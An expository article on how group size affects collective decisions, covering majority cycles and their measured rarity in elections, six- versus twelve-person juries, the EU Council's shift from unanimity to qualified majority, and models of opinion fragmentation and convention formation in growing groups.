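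To see where such a limit comes from, suppose that voters' ideal points are spread evenly over a triangle. When voters choose between the average point and a rival, a straight line passing between the two options separates their supporters. The most uneven split comes from a line parallel to one side of the triangle, just beside the average point. It leaves 4/9 of the voters in the corner and 5/9 on the other side, so the rival can win at most 55.6% of the vote. For voters spread evenly over a region in three dimensions, the limit is 57.8%, and it rises towards 63.2% as dimensions are added.

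The same geometry rules out cycles among victories of 64% or more. Any option that the average voter prefers to another gets at least 36.8% of the vote. If A beats B with 64%, B has only 36%, so the average voter must prefer A. Every such victory therefore matches the ranking of one hypothetical person, the average voter, and a single person's ranking contains no cycle.

The theorem applies to electorates so large that ideal points form a smooth distribution, which makes it more plausible for a nation than for a committee. Without its assumptions, cycles can occur even with a 64% threshold. Every majority in the three-person cycle is two-thirds, and a large electorate that clusters around three distant points can behave in the same way. The rule also settles many disputes in favour of the status quo. A reform with 60% support fails, and the theorem does not imply that the existing policy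 is near the average ideal point.

### Infinitely many voters

The limits above describe what happens as a finite electorate grows, but Arrow's theorem no longer applies when the electorate is infinite. The standard proof keeps splitting a decisive set until it reaches a single dictator, and an infinite set can be split forever. Fishburn showed in 1970 that some rules for infinitely many voters satisfy all of Arrow's conditions without a dictator.

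Such a rule must specify which sets of voters are decisive. The whole electorate must be decisive, and so must any set that contains a decisive set and the overlap between any two decisive sets. If the electorate is divided in two, exactly one part must be decisive. Mathematicians call a family of sets with these properties an ultrafilter. In a finite electorate, every ultrafilter consists of all the sets that contain one particular voter, who is the dictator.

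If the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, a rule can start by treating every set that leaves out only finitely many voters as decisive. No single voter is then decisive. But the rule must also choose between the odd-numbered and even-numbered voters, and do the same for every other division of the voters into two infinite groups, while satisfying all the conditions. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, guarantees that consistent choices exist but gives no procedure for making them.

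Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann's *Arrow's Theorem, Many Agents, and Invisible Dictators* (1972) made infinite electorates look like an even less attractive escape from Arrow's theorem. If an infinite electorate is divided into 1,000 groups of equal weight, Arrow's conditions imply that exactly one group is decisive, so 0.1% of the electorate can overrule everyone else. With a million groups, one millionth of the electorate can do so. Arbitrarily small groups can therefore dictate, even though no individual is a dictator. The result gives no reason to expect that real electorates, which are always finite, come closer to satisfying Arrow's conditions as they grow.

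### How often cycles occur in practice

Until recently, there was little evidence on actual cycles. In 2014, Van Deemen reviewed 37 studies covering 265 elections, large and small, of which 25 (9.4%) had cycles. That share may be too high, because researchers are more likely to report a cycle than the absence of one. He concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined 253 national elections in 59 countries, using surveys conducted after each vote between 1996 and 2021. The 424,413 respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like, and Barbaro and Kurella converted these ratings into rankings. Cycles left none of the 212 parliamentary elections and only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, without a Condorcet winner. The Peruvian cycle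 disappeared when they weighted the responses to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Only five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

The surveys averaged about 1,730 respondents each, so they could have missed a cycle in the electorate by chance. To test this, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from the respondents to each survey. For 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cycle. For another eleven, fewer than 1% of the samples did. Barbaro and Kurella had at first placed parties that a respondent had not rated at the bottom of that respondent's ranking, and the results also held when they treated these parties differently.

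Under impartial culture, about 9% of large electorates would have no Condorcet winner with three options, and about 37% with seven. The survey results differ from these figures because real rankings are far from random. For 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates, Barbaro and Kurella could reject the hypothesis that respondents were equally likely to place them at any rank. Respondents also tended to like a party less the further they perceived it to be from their own position on a left-right scale. But describing the ratings adequately took three underlying dimensions in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%. Having several dimensions need not produce a cycle, because a national election offers a short list of parties, whereas McKelvey's theorem allows any point in such a space as a proposal.

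The Dutch election of 2017 shows why even close contests seldom produce a majority cycle. Among the 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results would have created a cycle, but only about 50 respondents held the one strict ranking that would help to reverse both, with GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Most randomly added respondents would have rankings that work against the cycle.

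Other cross-country studies mostly agree. Barbaro and Kurella cite work by Lachat and Laslier that also found almost no cycles. But Desai and Kalandrakis found no strict Condorcet winner in the vast majority of 196 parliamentary elections, though in every one of them they identified at least one party that no rival beat. Their result casts doubt on how often one party beats all the others, but it doesn't show that cycles are common.

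Ballots from actual ranked elections give similar results. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American elections, most of them for public office and 28 for positions in the American Psychological Association. Cycles usually occur in close contests. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, three candidates formed a cycle in which one of the pairwise majorities was 11,370 to 11,322. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, also found a cycle in opinion poll data on Danish voters' preferences for prime minister.

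Online polls provide some evidence about the effect of size, because they range from a handful of voters to hundreds. *BallotRank* examined 22,309 polls from a free voting website and found a Condorcet winner in only 73.6%, though some of the rest may have had ties rather than cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the website, had earlier checked 10,354 of its polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Under impartial culture, cycles should become slightly more common with size, so the sharp fall suggests that the voters came from populations that leaned towards some options. However, larger polls may also have had fewer options or more familiar ones, so the fall may not be due to size alone.

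Researchers have reported cycles in several legislatures. The political scientist William Riker argued that amendments to a 1953 agricultural spending bill formed a cycle in the US House of Representatives, and others have found examples in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. Unlike voters in a national election, members of a legislature can write new amendments after learning what their colleagues want, which may allow them to create a cycle on purpose.

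Even without cycles, a sample can identify the wrong winner, so in 2002 Regenwetter and his colleagues proposed asking how often a sample's majority preferences differ from those of the population, using preference distributions modelled on surveys. For example, in the survey that Barbaro and Kurella used for the 2013 German election, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 had the opposite preference. All 10,000 samples drawn from these respondents produced a consistent ranking of the parties, but about a quarter put the Social Democrats first.

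A Condorcet winner does not always win the election, because most countries do not vote on parties in pairs. Regenwetter (2007), in *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods*, compared pairwise majority voting, the Borda count and plurality voting, which counts only first choices, in four American Psychological Association elections with five candidates each, and found that the methods largely agreed. In national elections, 93.4% of the Borda winners that Barbaro and Kurella identified were also Condorcet winners. But under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner became the largest party only 61% of the time. In the Netherlands in 2010, the Condorcet winner, D66, came sixth with 7% of the vote. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, Vicente Fox won the most votes, but the survey suggests that he would have lost to each of his rivals in a two-way race.

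## Juries and the Council of the European Union

Some groups that could decide by majority still require everyone's consent. An American criminal jury must normally be unanimous to convict or acquit. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, must be unanimous on subjects such as taxation and sanctions. Some American states have cut their juries from twelve people to six, while the Council has grown from six governments to twenty-seven. Jurors and ministers talk to one another before they decide, unlike the independent voters in the calculations so far.

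### Why American courts allow juries of six

English juries had twelve members for centuries, and until 1970 American courts generally assumed that the Constitution required twelve. Florida used six in all but capital cases. It refused Williams's request for twelve jurors, tried him before six and sentenced him to life in prison. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction. The justices called the number twelve a historical accident and held that a jury need only be large enough to deliberate, resist outside intimidation and represent a cross-section of the community. They expected juries of six to reach much the same results as juries of twelve and to deadlock about as often.

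The Court had very little evidence for this. *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury* (Smith and Saks, 2008) examines the six "experiments" that the Court cited. One article merely announced a planned test of six-person juries, and another summarised the impressions of three lawyers and a court clerk. The Court also reasoned that one dissenter among six faces the same pressure as two among twelve, because the majority outnumbers the minority by five to one in both cases. But the psychological studies it relied on had found that having an ally matters more than the ratio. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a unanimous majority of three swayed people far more than a majority of eight with one dissenter in it.

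Georgia then reduced its juries to five. One such jury convicted Claude Ballew, who managed a cinema in Atlanta, of showing an obscene film. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that five jurors were too few, but they disagreed on why. Justice Harry Blackmun cited a long list of studies that mostly found six jurors inferior to twelve, then reaffirmed that six were enough. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that "a line has to be drawn somewhere". According to *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*, no research then available had compared five jurors with six. Blackmun's clerk had warned him that if the assumptions behind *Williams* stood, five was as constitutional as six. The justices therefore set the minimum at six although nobody had measured a sudden decline below it.

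The Court has also changed its mind about unanimity. In the 1970s it let states convict on the votes of nine jurors out of twelve, but in 1979 it held that a jury of six must be unanimous. In 2020 it extended the unanimity requirement to all state trials for serious offences. Six-person juries are still allowed, but few states use them for grave crimes, and Smith and Saks counted only Florida and Connecticut in 2008.

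### Comparing six jurors with twelve

Michael Saks and Mollie Marti published a meta-analysis of research on jury size in 1997. It covered 17 studies that compared six jurors with twelve, nine of real juries and eight of mock juries, with 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors in all. Smith and Saks report that the strongest result was that larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups. The larger juries also deliberated longer, by an average of 44 minutes in real trials, and were more likely to hang, or end without a verdict. They hung more often in 11 of the 15 studies with usable data on hung juries, and the pooled result was very unlikely to be due to chance.

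The case for twelve jurors is weaker on the quality of verdicts. Larger juries remembered the evidence better, but only two studies tested this. The larger juries' verdicts were not significantly more consistent, and a few talkative members took up a greater share of the discussion. Saks worked on both the meta-analysis and the article that argues for overturning *Williams*.

The effect of jury size is hard to measure partly because most trials are not close. Juries of any sensible size would reach the same verdict in them. The Supreme Court cited an estimate that six and twelve jurors could disagree in at most 14% of cases. An experiment with an easy case will therefore find no effect of size. In a Michigan experiment, 16 mock juries watched a film of a civil trial, and none found for the plaintiff. Comparing real trials avoids this problem but creates others. Michigan introduced mediation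 and new rules on disclosing insurance limits in the same period that it halved the size of its civil juries, so the cases that reached a jury before and after the change may have differed.

In the best-known estimate of how jury size affects deadlock, the legal scholar Hans Zeisel put the share of hung juries at 5% with twelve members and 2.4% with six. The first figure is close to the 5.5% that he and Harry Kalven reported in *The American Jury* (1966) for 3,576 trials from the 1950s. But rates can vary far more than this from one place to another. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) reports that 12.2% of juries in California's ten largest counties hung between 1971 and 1973, with county averages from about 5% in San Bernardino to 21% in Alameda. Courts also differ in what they count as a hung jury. Some include any jury that fails to agree on even one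 charge, and others only those that fail to agree on all of them. Because of these differences, comparing six-member juries in one state with twelve-member juries in another would reveal little about the effect of size.

### From a divided first ballot to a verdict

Suppose that 90% of potential jurors would vote to convict after hearing the evidence, and that each juror votes independently on the first ballot. The chance of a unanimous vote to convict is then 0.9⁶ for six jurors and 0.9¹² for twelve. The table shows these figures beside Zeisel's estimates of how often juries hang.

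| | Six jurors | Twelve jurors |
|---|---|---|
| No dissenter on the first ballot | 53% | 28% |
| One dissenter | 35% | 38% |
| Two or more dissenters | 11% | 34% |
| Hung juries (Zeisel) | 2.4% | 5% |

On these assumptions, 47% of small juries and 72% of large ones would start out divided, yet well over 90% of the divided juries would reach a verdict. Something in the jury room therefore removes most of the disagreement that independent voting predicts, though slightly less of it in large juries. Doubling the size of the jury makes a divided first ballot about one and a half times as likely, but it roughly doubles the rate of deadlock. Asch's finding about allies may explain this, because a dissenter on a larger jury is much more likely to have an ally.

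The 90% figure is only an illustration, while Zeisel's estimates cover a mixture of weak and strong cases. If only 60% of potential jurors favoured conviction, 95% of six-person juries and nearly all twelve-person juries would start out divided. The size of the gap between predicted division and observed deadlock therefore depends on how close the cases are, but some gap remains unless almost every case is so clear that jurors hardly ever disagree.

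Records of hung juries also suggest that dissenters need allies. In 42% of the hung juries that Kalven and Zeisel examined, only one or two jurors held out at the end, but these holdouts had usually belonged to a minority of three to six when deliberations began. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that one or two jurors could rarely hold out to the end unless others had agreed with them at the start.

Psychologists distinguish two ways a group can change a dissenter's vote. In *informational influence*, the other jurors' arguments or recollections convince him. In *normative influence*, he votes with them to avoid their disapproval. The verdict is unanimous in both cases, but under normative influence the dissenter still disagrees with it.

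### Changed minds and silent dissent

The National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, collected the most detailed evidence on which of these happens. In 2000 and 2001 it surveyed jurors, judges and lawyers in nearly 400 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., and 92% of the jurors replied (*A Profile of Hung Juries*). *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) used the answers of 3,497 jurors to study how they had formed their opinions.

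About 62% of jurors said they had changed their minds at least once during the trial, and 24% said they had done so during deliberations. The first ballot still predicted the verdict well. When at least eight of twelve jurors, or a similar majority, initially favoured conviction, the jury convicted 89% of the time. But 80% of the juries that began almost evenly split moved towards a conviction or an acquittal, which they could hardly have done without some jurors changing their votes. This is evidence against Kalven and Zeisel's view, based on a similar first-ballot pattern, that deliberation hardly matters.

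The survey also asked jurors what their verdict would have been as a jury of one. In at least 38% of juries, one or more members would have decided differently from the group. The share rises to 54% when their answers are compared with the jury's final vote instead of its overall verdict across all charges. The dissenters numbered 351, about 10% of jurors. (The article's abstract gives "over one-third of jurors", which fits the figure for juries.) Of these 351, 82 held out and hung the jury. The other 269, about three in four, went along with a result they would not have chosen.

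If the dissenters had been scattered at random, roughly 60% of juries would have had at least one, since nine or ten members of a typical jury answered the survey. The actual figure was 38%, so jurors who sat together agreed more than randomly grouped jurors would have. Persuasion could explain this, but so could the evidence, because everyone on a jury heard the same case and some cases were clearer than others.

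Conforming dissenters were less satisfied with the decision than jurors in the majority, rating it 4.9 on a seven-point scale against 6.1. They were also less sure of their first vote, and more than 40% reported changing their minds during deliberations, compared with about a quarter of other jurors. Many of them seem to have wavered, rather than staying firm and keeping quiet in order to go home. Some may have been persuaded for a while and then had second thoughts. The question is also ambiguous, and Waters and Hans accept that some jurors may have described the opinion they held before deliberating, or the verdict they would have liked if the judge's instructions had not bound them.

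Dissenters were much more willing to block a conviction than an acquittal. Among 167 jurors who would have acquitted when the majority wanted to convict, 35% hung the jury. Among 184 in the opposite position, only 12.5% did. This would make sense if jurors think it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one, and so resist the pressure to conform more strongly when the majority wants to convict.

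Procedure may affect deadlock too. In mock-jury experiments by Reid Hastie and his colleagues, juries that opened with a public vote and organised the discussion around verdicts hung more often than juries that first pieced together what had happened and voted later. Waters and Hans also found more dissenters on juries that voted early, though jurors who already sense disagreement may call a vote sooner.

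### The Council grows from six members to twenty-seven

A case can continue after a hung jury. In California in the early 1970s, prosecutors retried about a third of the defendants whose juries hung, and most of the other defendants' cases ended in a plea agreement or a dismissal. When the Council of the European Union fails to agree, the existing law stays in place, which gives an advantage to any government that prefers it.

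The founding treaty of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, required unanimity for some decisions and a *qualified majority* for others. A qualified majority is a threshold well above half, which in the Council takes account of countries' size. At first France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws, needed 12 of these 17 votes. Six governments can vote yes or no in 64 different ways, of which 14 produced a qualified majority and only one is unanimous. (Luxembourg's vote could never change the result on such a proposal, because the other countries' votes were all even numbers and so was the threshold.)

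France resisted the planned spread of majority voting and boycotted the Council in 1965. The Luxembourg compromise of 1966 ended the boycott with a political understanding that talks would continue when a country considered its very important interests to be at stake. In practice this worked much like a veto for years. Later treaties brought majority voting back and extended it while the membership grew:

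| Year | Members | Changes to voting at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 9 | The Luxembourg compromise still shapes practice |
| 1986 | 12 | Single European Act (1987) applies majority voting to most single-market laws |
| 1995 | 15 | Maastricht (1993) and Amsterdam (1999) treaties extend it to more subjects |
| 2004 | 25 | Treaty of Nice (2003) extends it again and changes countries' votes |
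| 2007 | 27 | Lisbon treaty (2009) makes it the ordinary rule |
| 2013 | 28 | New thresholds replace weighted votes from 2014 |
| 2020 | 27 | The United Kingdom leaves |

Under the current rule, a Commission proposal passes if it has the support of 55% of member states (15 of 27) and they represent at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four countries must oppose a proposal to block it on population alone.

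Without majority voting, each new member state would have made agreement less likely. If each government independently supported a proposal with probability 0.9, all twenty-seven would agree only 6% of the time, compared with 53% for the original six. Like jurors, governments do not decide independently. Their diplomats negotiate for months before a vote, and even where a qualified majority would be enough, ministers usually try to find a text that nobody opposes. They also trade concessions across subjects, which jurors are not supposed to do because they must decide one case on its evidence.

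### Whether enlargement slowed the Council

Most theories predict that a larger Council will find it harder to act. Hertz and Leuffen (2009) describe two of them in *Gridlock after Enlargement?*. The first concerns veto players, whose agreement is necessary for a change. Adding veto players can shrink but never enlarge the set of changes that all of them accept. The second, voting power theory, predicts fewer laws when a smaller share of the possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a proposal.

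Hertz and Leuffen (2011) argue in *Too Big to Run?* that enlargement should slow decisions by raising transaction costs, the time and effort it takes to organise an agreement. Each new member adds a government to consult and another set of demands to reconcile. They tested this with a Cox regression on the time that directives, regulations and decisions took to pass. A Cox regression estimates how different factors raise or lower the chance that a pending proposal will be adopted at a given moment. Their model allowed the factors to change while a proposal was pending, which matters because some proposals were introduced under one membership and adopted under the next.

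The number of laws passed gives less reason to worry about enlargement than the time taken to pass them. *Business as usual* (2008) found that larger membership did not significantly reduce legislative output. Output rose and fell around the dates of enlargement because existing members changed their behaviour in anticipation of the newcomers, but the normal flow of laws later resumed. A simple comparison of output before and after an enlargement can therefore mislead. If governments rush through their business in the year before, output will drop the year after even if the new members cause no difficulty.

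These findings needn't contradict each other. A Council that takes longer over each law can pass as many as before if it handles more at once. It can also keep up its numbers by passing less ambitious laws, which would not show up in a count of laws. In *Group Size and Formalization*, Hertz and Leuffen looked at the content of decisions, using the positions of 27 member states, the Commission and the European Parliament on 120 issues. They had expected a larger Council to follow its formal procedures more closely and rely less on informal compromise. The data did not support this, but Hertz and Leuffen found early signs that outcomes were staying closer to the status quo.

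None of these studies can isolate the effect of size, because the voting rules changed at around the same time as the membership. The Single European Act came into force a year after Spain and Portugal joined, and the Treaty of Nice a year before ten new members joined in 2004. Governments changed the rules partly because they expected a larger group to get stuck. If a larger membership slows decisions and majority voting speeds them up, a study may find no overall change because the two effects cancel out. *Impact of Eastern Enlargement* (2010) warns that a lack of change may mean that the theories are wrong, but may also mean that the measurements are faulty or that other mechanisms have offset the expected effect.

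Comparing only laws passed under the same rule would help, but it introduces selection bias. Governments kept unanimity for the subjects on which they least wanted to be outvoted, so slow progress on tax may be due to the subject as much as the rule. The European Parliament also gained more say over legislation in the same decades, so its agreement was often needed too. Enlargement brought in countries with different incomes, histories and interests, and *Business as usual* could separate group size from this diversity in theory but had trouble doing so in the data. The evidence against a general paralysis of EU lawmaking is therefore stronger than the evidence on what a larger group would have done under unchanged rules.

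### The price of everyone's consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a reason why groups give up unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up, and who considers two kinds of cost. *External costs* are the losses the person can expect from decisions made against their will. These fall as more members have to consent, and reach zero under unanimity. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise with the number of members who must consent, and rise steeply near unanimity, because the last few members know they can block a decision and hold out for favours. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

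An invented example shows why the best rule can change with the size of the group. Suppose each member's expected loss from being outvoted is €900 times the square of the share of members whose consent is not needed. Reconciling each pair of members whose consent is needed costs €36, and all members split the total equally.

| Members | Consents needed | External cost per member | Decision-making cost per member | Total |
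|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | €25 | €60 | €85 |
| 6 | 6 | €0 | €90 | €90 |
| 27 | 18 | €100 | €204 | €304 |
| 27 | 27 | €0 | €468 | €468 |

For six members, the cheapest rule requires five consents, and unanimity costs each member only €5 more. For 27 members, the cheapest rule requires 18 consents, and unanimity costs each member €164 more. Members' preferences are the same in both groups, but bargaining is more expensive in the larger one because 27 members form 351 pairs, while six form only 15.

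When a group relaxes unanimity, each member loses protection against decisions that hurt them. In the example, every member of the larger group accepts an expected loss of €100 in return for cheaper bargaining. The trade looks worse when more is at stake. If being outvoted cost ten times as much, the cheapest rule for the larger group would require 26 consents out of 27. This plausibly explains why governments accepted majority voting on product standards long before they would consider it for foreign policy.

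New members with different interests make bargaining harder, which favours a lower voting threshold, but they also make it more dangerous to be outvoted, which favours a higher one. Buchanan and Tullock's model therefore does not imply that every growing group should relax its rules. The model also treats unanimity as free of external costs, although a single veto can seriously harm members who need a change. For example, a country that wants help against a foreign threat may lose more from a blocked decision than from a bad one.

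The trade-off is different for juries because the defendant suffers most of the harm from a wrong conviction. Majority verdicts reduce deadlock, but perhaps by less than one might expect. Kalven and Zeisel found that 3.1% of juries hung where a majority was enough, against 5.6% where the law required unanimity. Under majority rules, jurors deliberate for less time and often stop as soon as they have the necessary votes, so they may never fully hear the remaining dissenters.

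### The vetoes that remain

The EU treaties still require unanimity for most foreign policy decisions, including sanctions, and for most tax measures, the long-term budget and the admission of new members. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Hungary has repeatedly used its veto to delay or weaken joint decisions, and the other governments have looked for ways around the veto.

In December 2023, the leaders of the member states had to agree unanimously to open membership talks with Ukraine. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, opposed the decision but left the room while the other 26 leaders took it. Like a conforming juror, he allowed a unanimous result that he publicly rejected. The dispute continued, and Hungary used its veto at later stages of the talks.

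Changing the legal basis of a decision can have the same effect as changing the voting rule. EU sanctions had frozen Russia's central bank reserves, but the freeze needed unanimous renewal every six months. In December 2025, the Council used an emergency clause on economic difficulties to freeze the reserves for longer by qualified majority, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. The same month, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine under an arrangement that spared Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from sharing the cost. The three countries dropped their opposition in return for the exemption, much as Buchanan and Tullock would expect when one member's consent becomes very hard to obtain.

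Nine governments, including those of France and Germany, formed a group in 2023 to promote majority voting in foreign policy. They argued that a larger EU facing more hostile powers could not wait for every member to agree. Opponents, especially in smaller countries, reply that a veto is their only sure protection when larger states have different interests. The treaties contain "passerelle" clauses, which allow the EU to move many subjects to majority voting without rewriting the treaties. But the leaders must agree unanimously to use one, so any government can block the change.

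## Growing groups and shared conventions among people

When the Council of the European Union admits new members, its voting rules and mix of interests also change, so its history cannot isolate the effect of size. Models and experiments can hold the rules fixed while a group grows. In some, opinions diverge as people join, while in others, larger populations settle on the same conventions more reliably than small ones.

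### Admitting newcomers one at a time

Meng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Disagreement and fragmentation in growing groups*, modelled a group that starts with one or more like-minded founders. Applicants arrive one at a time, each with a random yes-or-no opinion on every topic, and one randomly chosen member decides whether to let the applicant in. Members favour people like themselves but err at a rate η, which lies between zero and one half. The chance of acceptance is

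1/2 + (a − b)/(a + b) × (1/2 − η),

where a is the number of topics on which the two people agree and b the number on which they disagree. With a single topic, a member accepts a like-minded applicant with probability 1 − η and an opponent with probability η. Nobody in the model ever leaves the group or changes their mind.

Suppose there is one topic, one founder and an error rate of 0.1. The founder chooses the first newcomer, who therefore shares the founder's opinion 90% of the time. Later on, some of the people choosing are dissenters, who mostly let in other dissenters. If 90% of the group hold the founder's opinion, only 82% of newcomers will (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so each admission tends to dilute the majority. Averaged over many runs, the formulas give:

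| Members | Share with the founder's opinion | Average pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 78% |
| 100 | 71% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 52% |
| 1 million | 53% | 50% |

Results vary a good deal from run to run because the earliest admissions influence all the later ones. With 100 members, the standard deviation of the share is about 16 percentage points.

The majority's lead over an even split shrinks like n^(−2η), so at this error rate a tenfold increase in membership removes 37% of it. If members who have already approved many newcomers are more likely to be asked again, early members have more influence and the lead shrinks only like n^(−η). In both versions, the lead goes to zero as the group grows without limit, however small the error rate. With several topics, every combination of opinions becomes equally common. Meng and colleagues call this state fragmentation and conclude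 that it is "inevitable" in large groups. They use the word for a mixture of opinions, since the group in the model never breaks up.

When errors are rare, a group must be very large before agreement falls much. With one topic, one founder and an error rate of 1%, a group of eight billion people would still have about 82% on the founder's side. Extra topics have a much stronger effect. With two topics and an error rate of 10%, only 54% of a group of 100 share the founder's opinion on either topic, compared with 71% when there is just one. Much of the fragmentation with two topics comes from the acceptance rule rather than from errors. The rule lets in half of the applicants who agree with the member on one topic and disagree on the other, so opinions scatter even if nobody errs.

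### Who applies and who decides

Three of the same researchers had already worked out the one-topic case with different applicants and different admission rules. In Fenoaltea, Meng and colleagues (2021), *Phase transitions in growing groups*, a share f of the applicants hold the founders' opinion, and k randomly chosen members must all approve each newcomer. The share s of a very large group that holds the founders' opinion then satisfies

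s/(1 − s) = f/(1 − f) × (w/(1 − w))ᵏ,

where w = (1 − η)s + η(1 − s) is the chance that a random member approves an applicant with that opinion. The odds that a newcomer holds the founders' opinion start from the odds among the applicants, and each required approval multiplies them by w/(1 − w). With an error rate of 0.1, the results are very different from one case to another:

| Applicants with the founders' opinion | Who must approve | Share in a very large group |
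|---|---|---|
| 50% | One random member | 50% |
| 60% | One random member | 83% |
| 40% | One random member | 17% |
| 50% | Always the same founder | 90% |
| 50% | Two random members | 98% |
| 40% | Two random members | 97% |

Only the first case ends in fragmentation. If 60% of applicants hold the founders' opinion, the group becomes more uniform than the pool it recruits from. If only 40% hold it, the founders end up in a small minority, but two random members agree about 72% of the time. Agreement in this group falls at first, then recovers around the opposite opinion. Fenoaltea and colleagues compare such a reversal to Italy's Five Star Movement, which went from eurosceptic to pro-European as it grew. A party can also change course because its leaders or members change their minds, which the model does not allow for.

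A second judge makes such a difference because an opponent gets in only if both judges approve. If applicants are evenly split, the founders' majority survives as long as the error rate is below 1/2 − 1/(2k), where k is the number of judges. This limit is 25% for two judges and 33% for three. If most applicants are opponents, the outcome also depends on luck, since a few early mistakes can permanently tip a small group towards the other opinion.

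Meng and colleagues chose a single judge to represent groups that form spontaneously, such as a circle of friends in which anyone can bring someone along. A single judge seems reasonable for friends, but not for a university or a company with a hiring committee.

The result also depends on members never changing their minds. If one newcomer in ten adopts the majority opinion on joining, and everything else stays as in the first row of the table, the majority levels off at about 68% instead of drifting towards 50%. Fragmentation is therefore inevitable only under a particular combination of assumptions, and fairly small changes to any of them can prevent it. Meng and colleagues suggest adding peer influence, several judges and members who quit.

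Both papers cite research that found less cohesion in larger groups, including a study of trust between nationalities as the European Union expanded. But the EU became more diverse as well as larger, and neither paper fits its model to data from a real group.

### Larger populations find the same words

People who need to understand one another have a reason to give up their own habits. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) studied how people do this when they have to name unfamiliar things. Societies that developed separately often divide up colours, plants and family relations in similar ways, even though larger populations bring in more ideas and so might be expected to develop more varied and less predictable vocabularies.

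The researchers recruited 1,480 Americans online and placed them at random in 80 pairs or in networks of 6, 8, 24 or 50 people, with 15 networks of each size. They created a series of 1,500 shapes that changed gradually from one to the next, with no natural boundaries. In each round, everyone played with a random partner from their own network. One player saw three shapes, one highlighted, and typed a label of up to six characters for it. The other player saw the same shapes in a different order and had to pick the one the label referred to. Both players earned ten cents if they succeeded and lost one cent if they failed. Everyone played at least 100 rounds, without knowing who their partner was or how many people were in the network.

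Each population ended up with three to five established labels. The researchers then measured the overlap between separate populations of the same size, dividing the number of labels two populations shared by the number that either used. The overlap averaged 6% for pairs and 50% for networks of 50. Giving the pairs more rounds only entrenched the differences between them.

This is a different kind of agreement from the one in the growth model. It measures whether one population resembles another, not whether the members of either think alike. Two partners can understand each other perfectly with labels that nobody else would choose. People in larger networks came across more different labels.

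Guilbeault and colleagues attribute the convergence to critical mass. Players proposed nearly 5,000 labels, most of them very rare, but a few, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently. Once about a quarter of a network has come up with a label, the others hear it often enough to adopt it. In a small network, chance has a large effect on which labels reach that share. As an invented example, suppose 40% of people would think of one label and 10% of another. In a network of six, at least a quarter of the members would think of the common label 77% of the time and the rare one 11% of the time. In a network of 50, those figures would be 99% and 0.1%.

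To test whether the common labels had spread simply because they were better descriptions, the researchers set up six more networks of 24 people and told 37% of the players to use rare labels, such as "sumo" for the shapes that others usually called "crab". All six networks adopted the planted labels. Pairs had also often failed to adopt "crab" when one partner suggested it. How often people used a label therefore mattered a great deal, although it remains unclear why so many people thought of a crab in the first place. All the players lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language, so the experiment does not show what would happen if larger networks also brought in people with different languages or habits.

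### From a slight majority to unanimity

In the naming game, players who switched labels had little to lose. Vilela, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic consensus dynamics for decentralized decision systems*, simulated agents who give way even more readily. Each agent holds one of two opinions and has links to some randomly chosen others. At each step, one random agent adopts the majority opinion among its neighbours, or picks at random if they are evenly divided. The table shows what happened when 51% of the agents started with the same opinion and each had ten neighbours on average:

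| Agents | Everyone adopts the initial majority's opinion | Everyone adopts the other opinion | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.3% | 39.6% | 627 |
| 1,000 | 78.1% | 21.8% | 10,299 |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 123,020 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 0% | 684,501 |

Almost every run ended in unanimity, whatever the number of agents, but the initial majority was more likely to win in larger networks. A 51% share is a lead of only two agents among 100, which a few chance events can reverse. Among 10,000 agents it is a lead of 200, while the typical size of random fluctuations grows only as √n, where n is the number of agents. The range of starting shares that leave the outcome in doubt therefore narrows as 1/√n. By that rule, a network of 100 would need to start at about 60% to be as predictable as a network of 10,000 that starts at 51%.

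The number of steps grows slightly faster than the number of agents, rising from about six per agent in the smallest network to 14 in the largest. If agents can update at the same time, a network 500 times as large takes only about twice as long.

Having fewer links does more harm. When each of 10,000 agents had five neighbours instead of ten, the initial majority won in only 85.6% of runs, and about 12% of runs had not reached unanimity after two million steps. Local clusters of agents who support one another can apparently resist the rest of the network for a long time.

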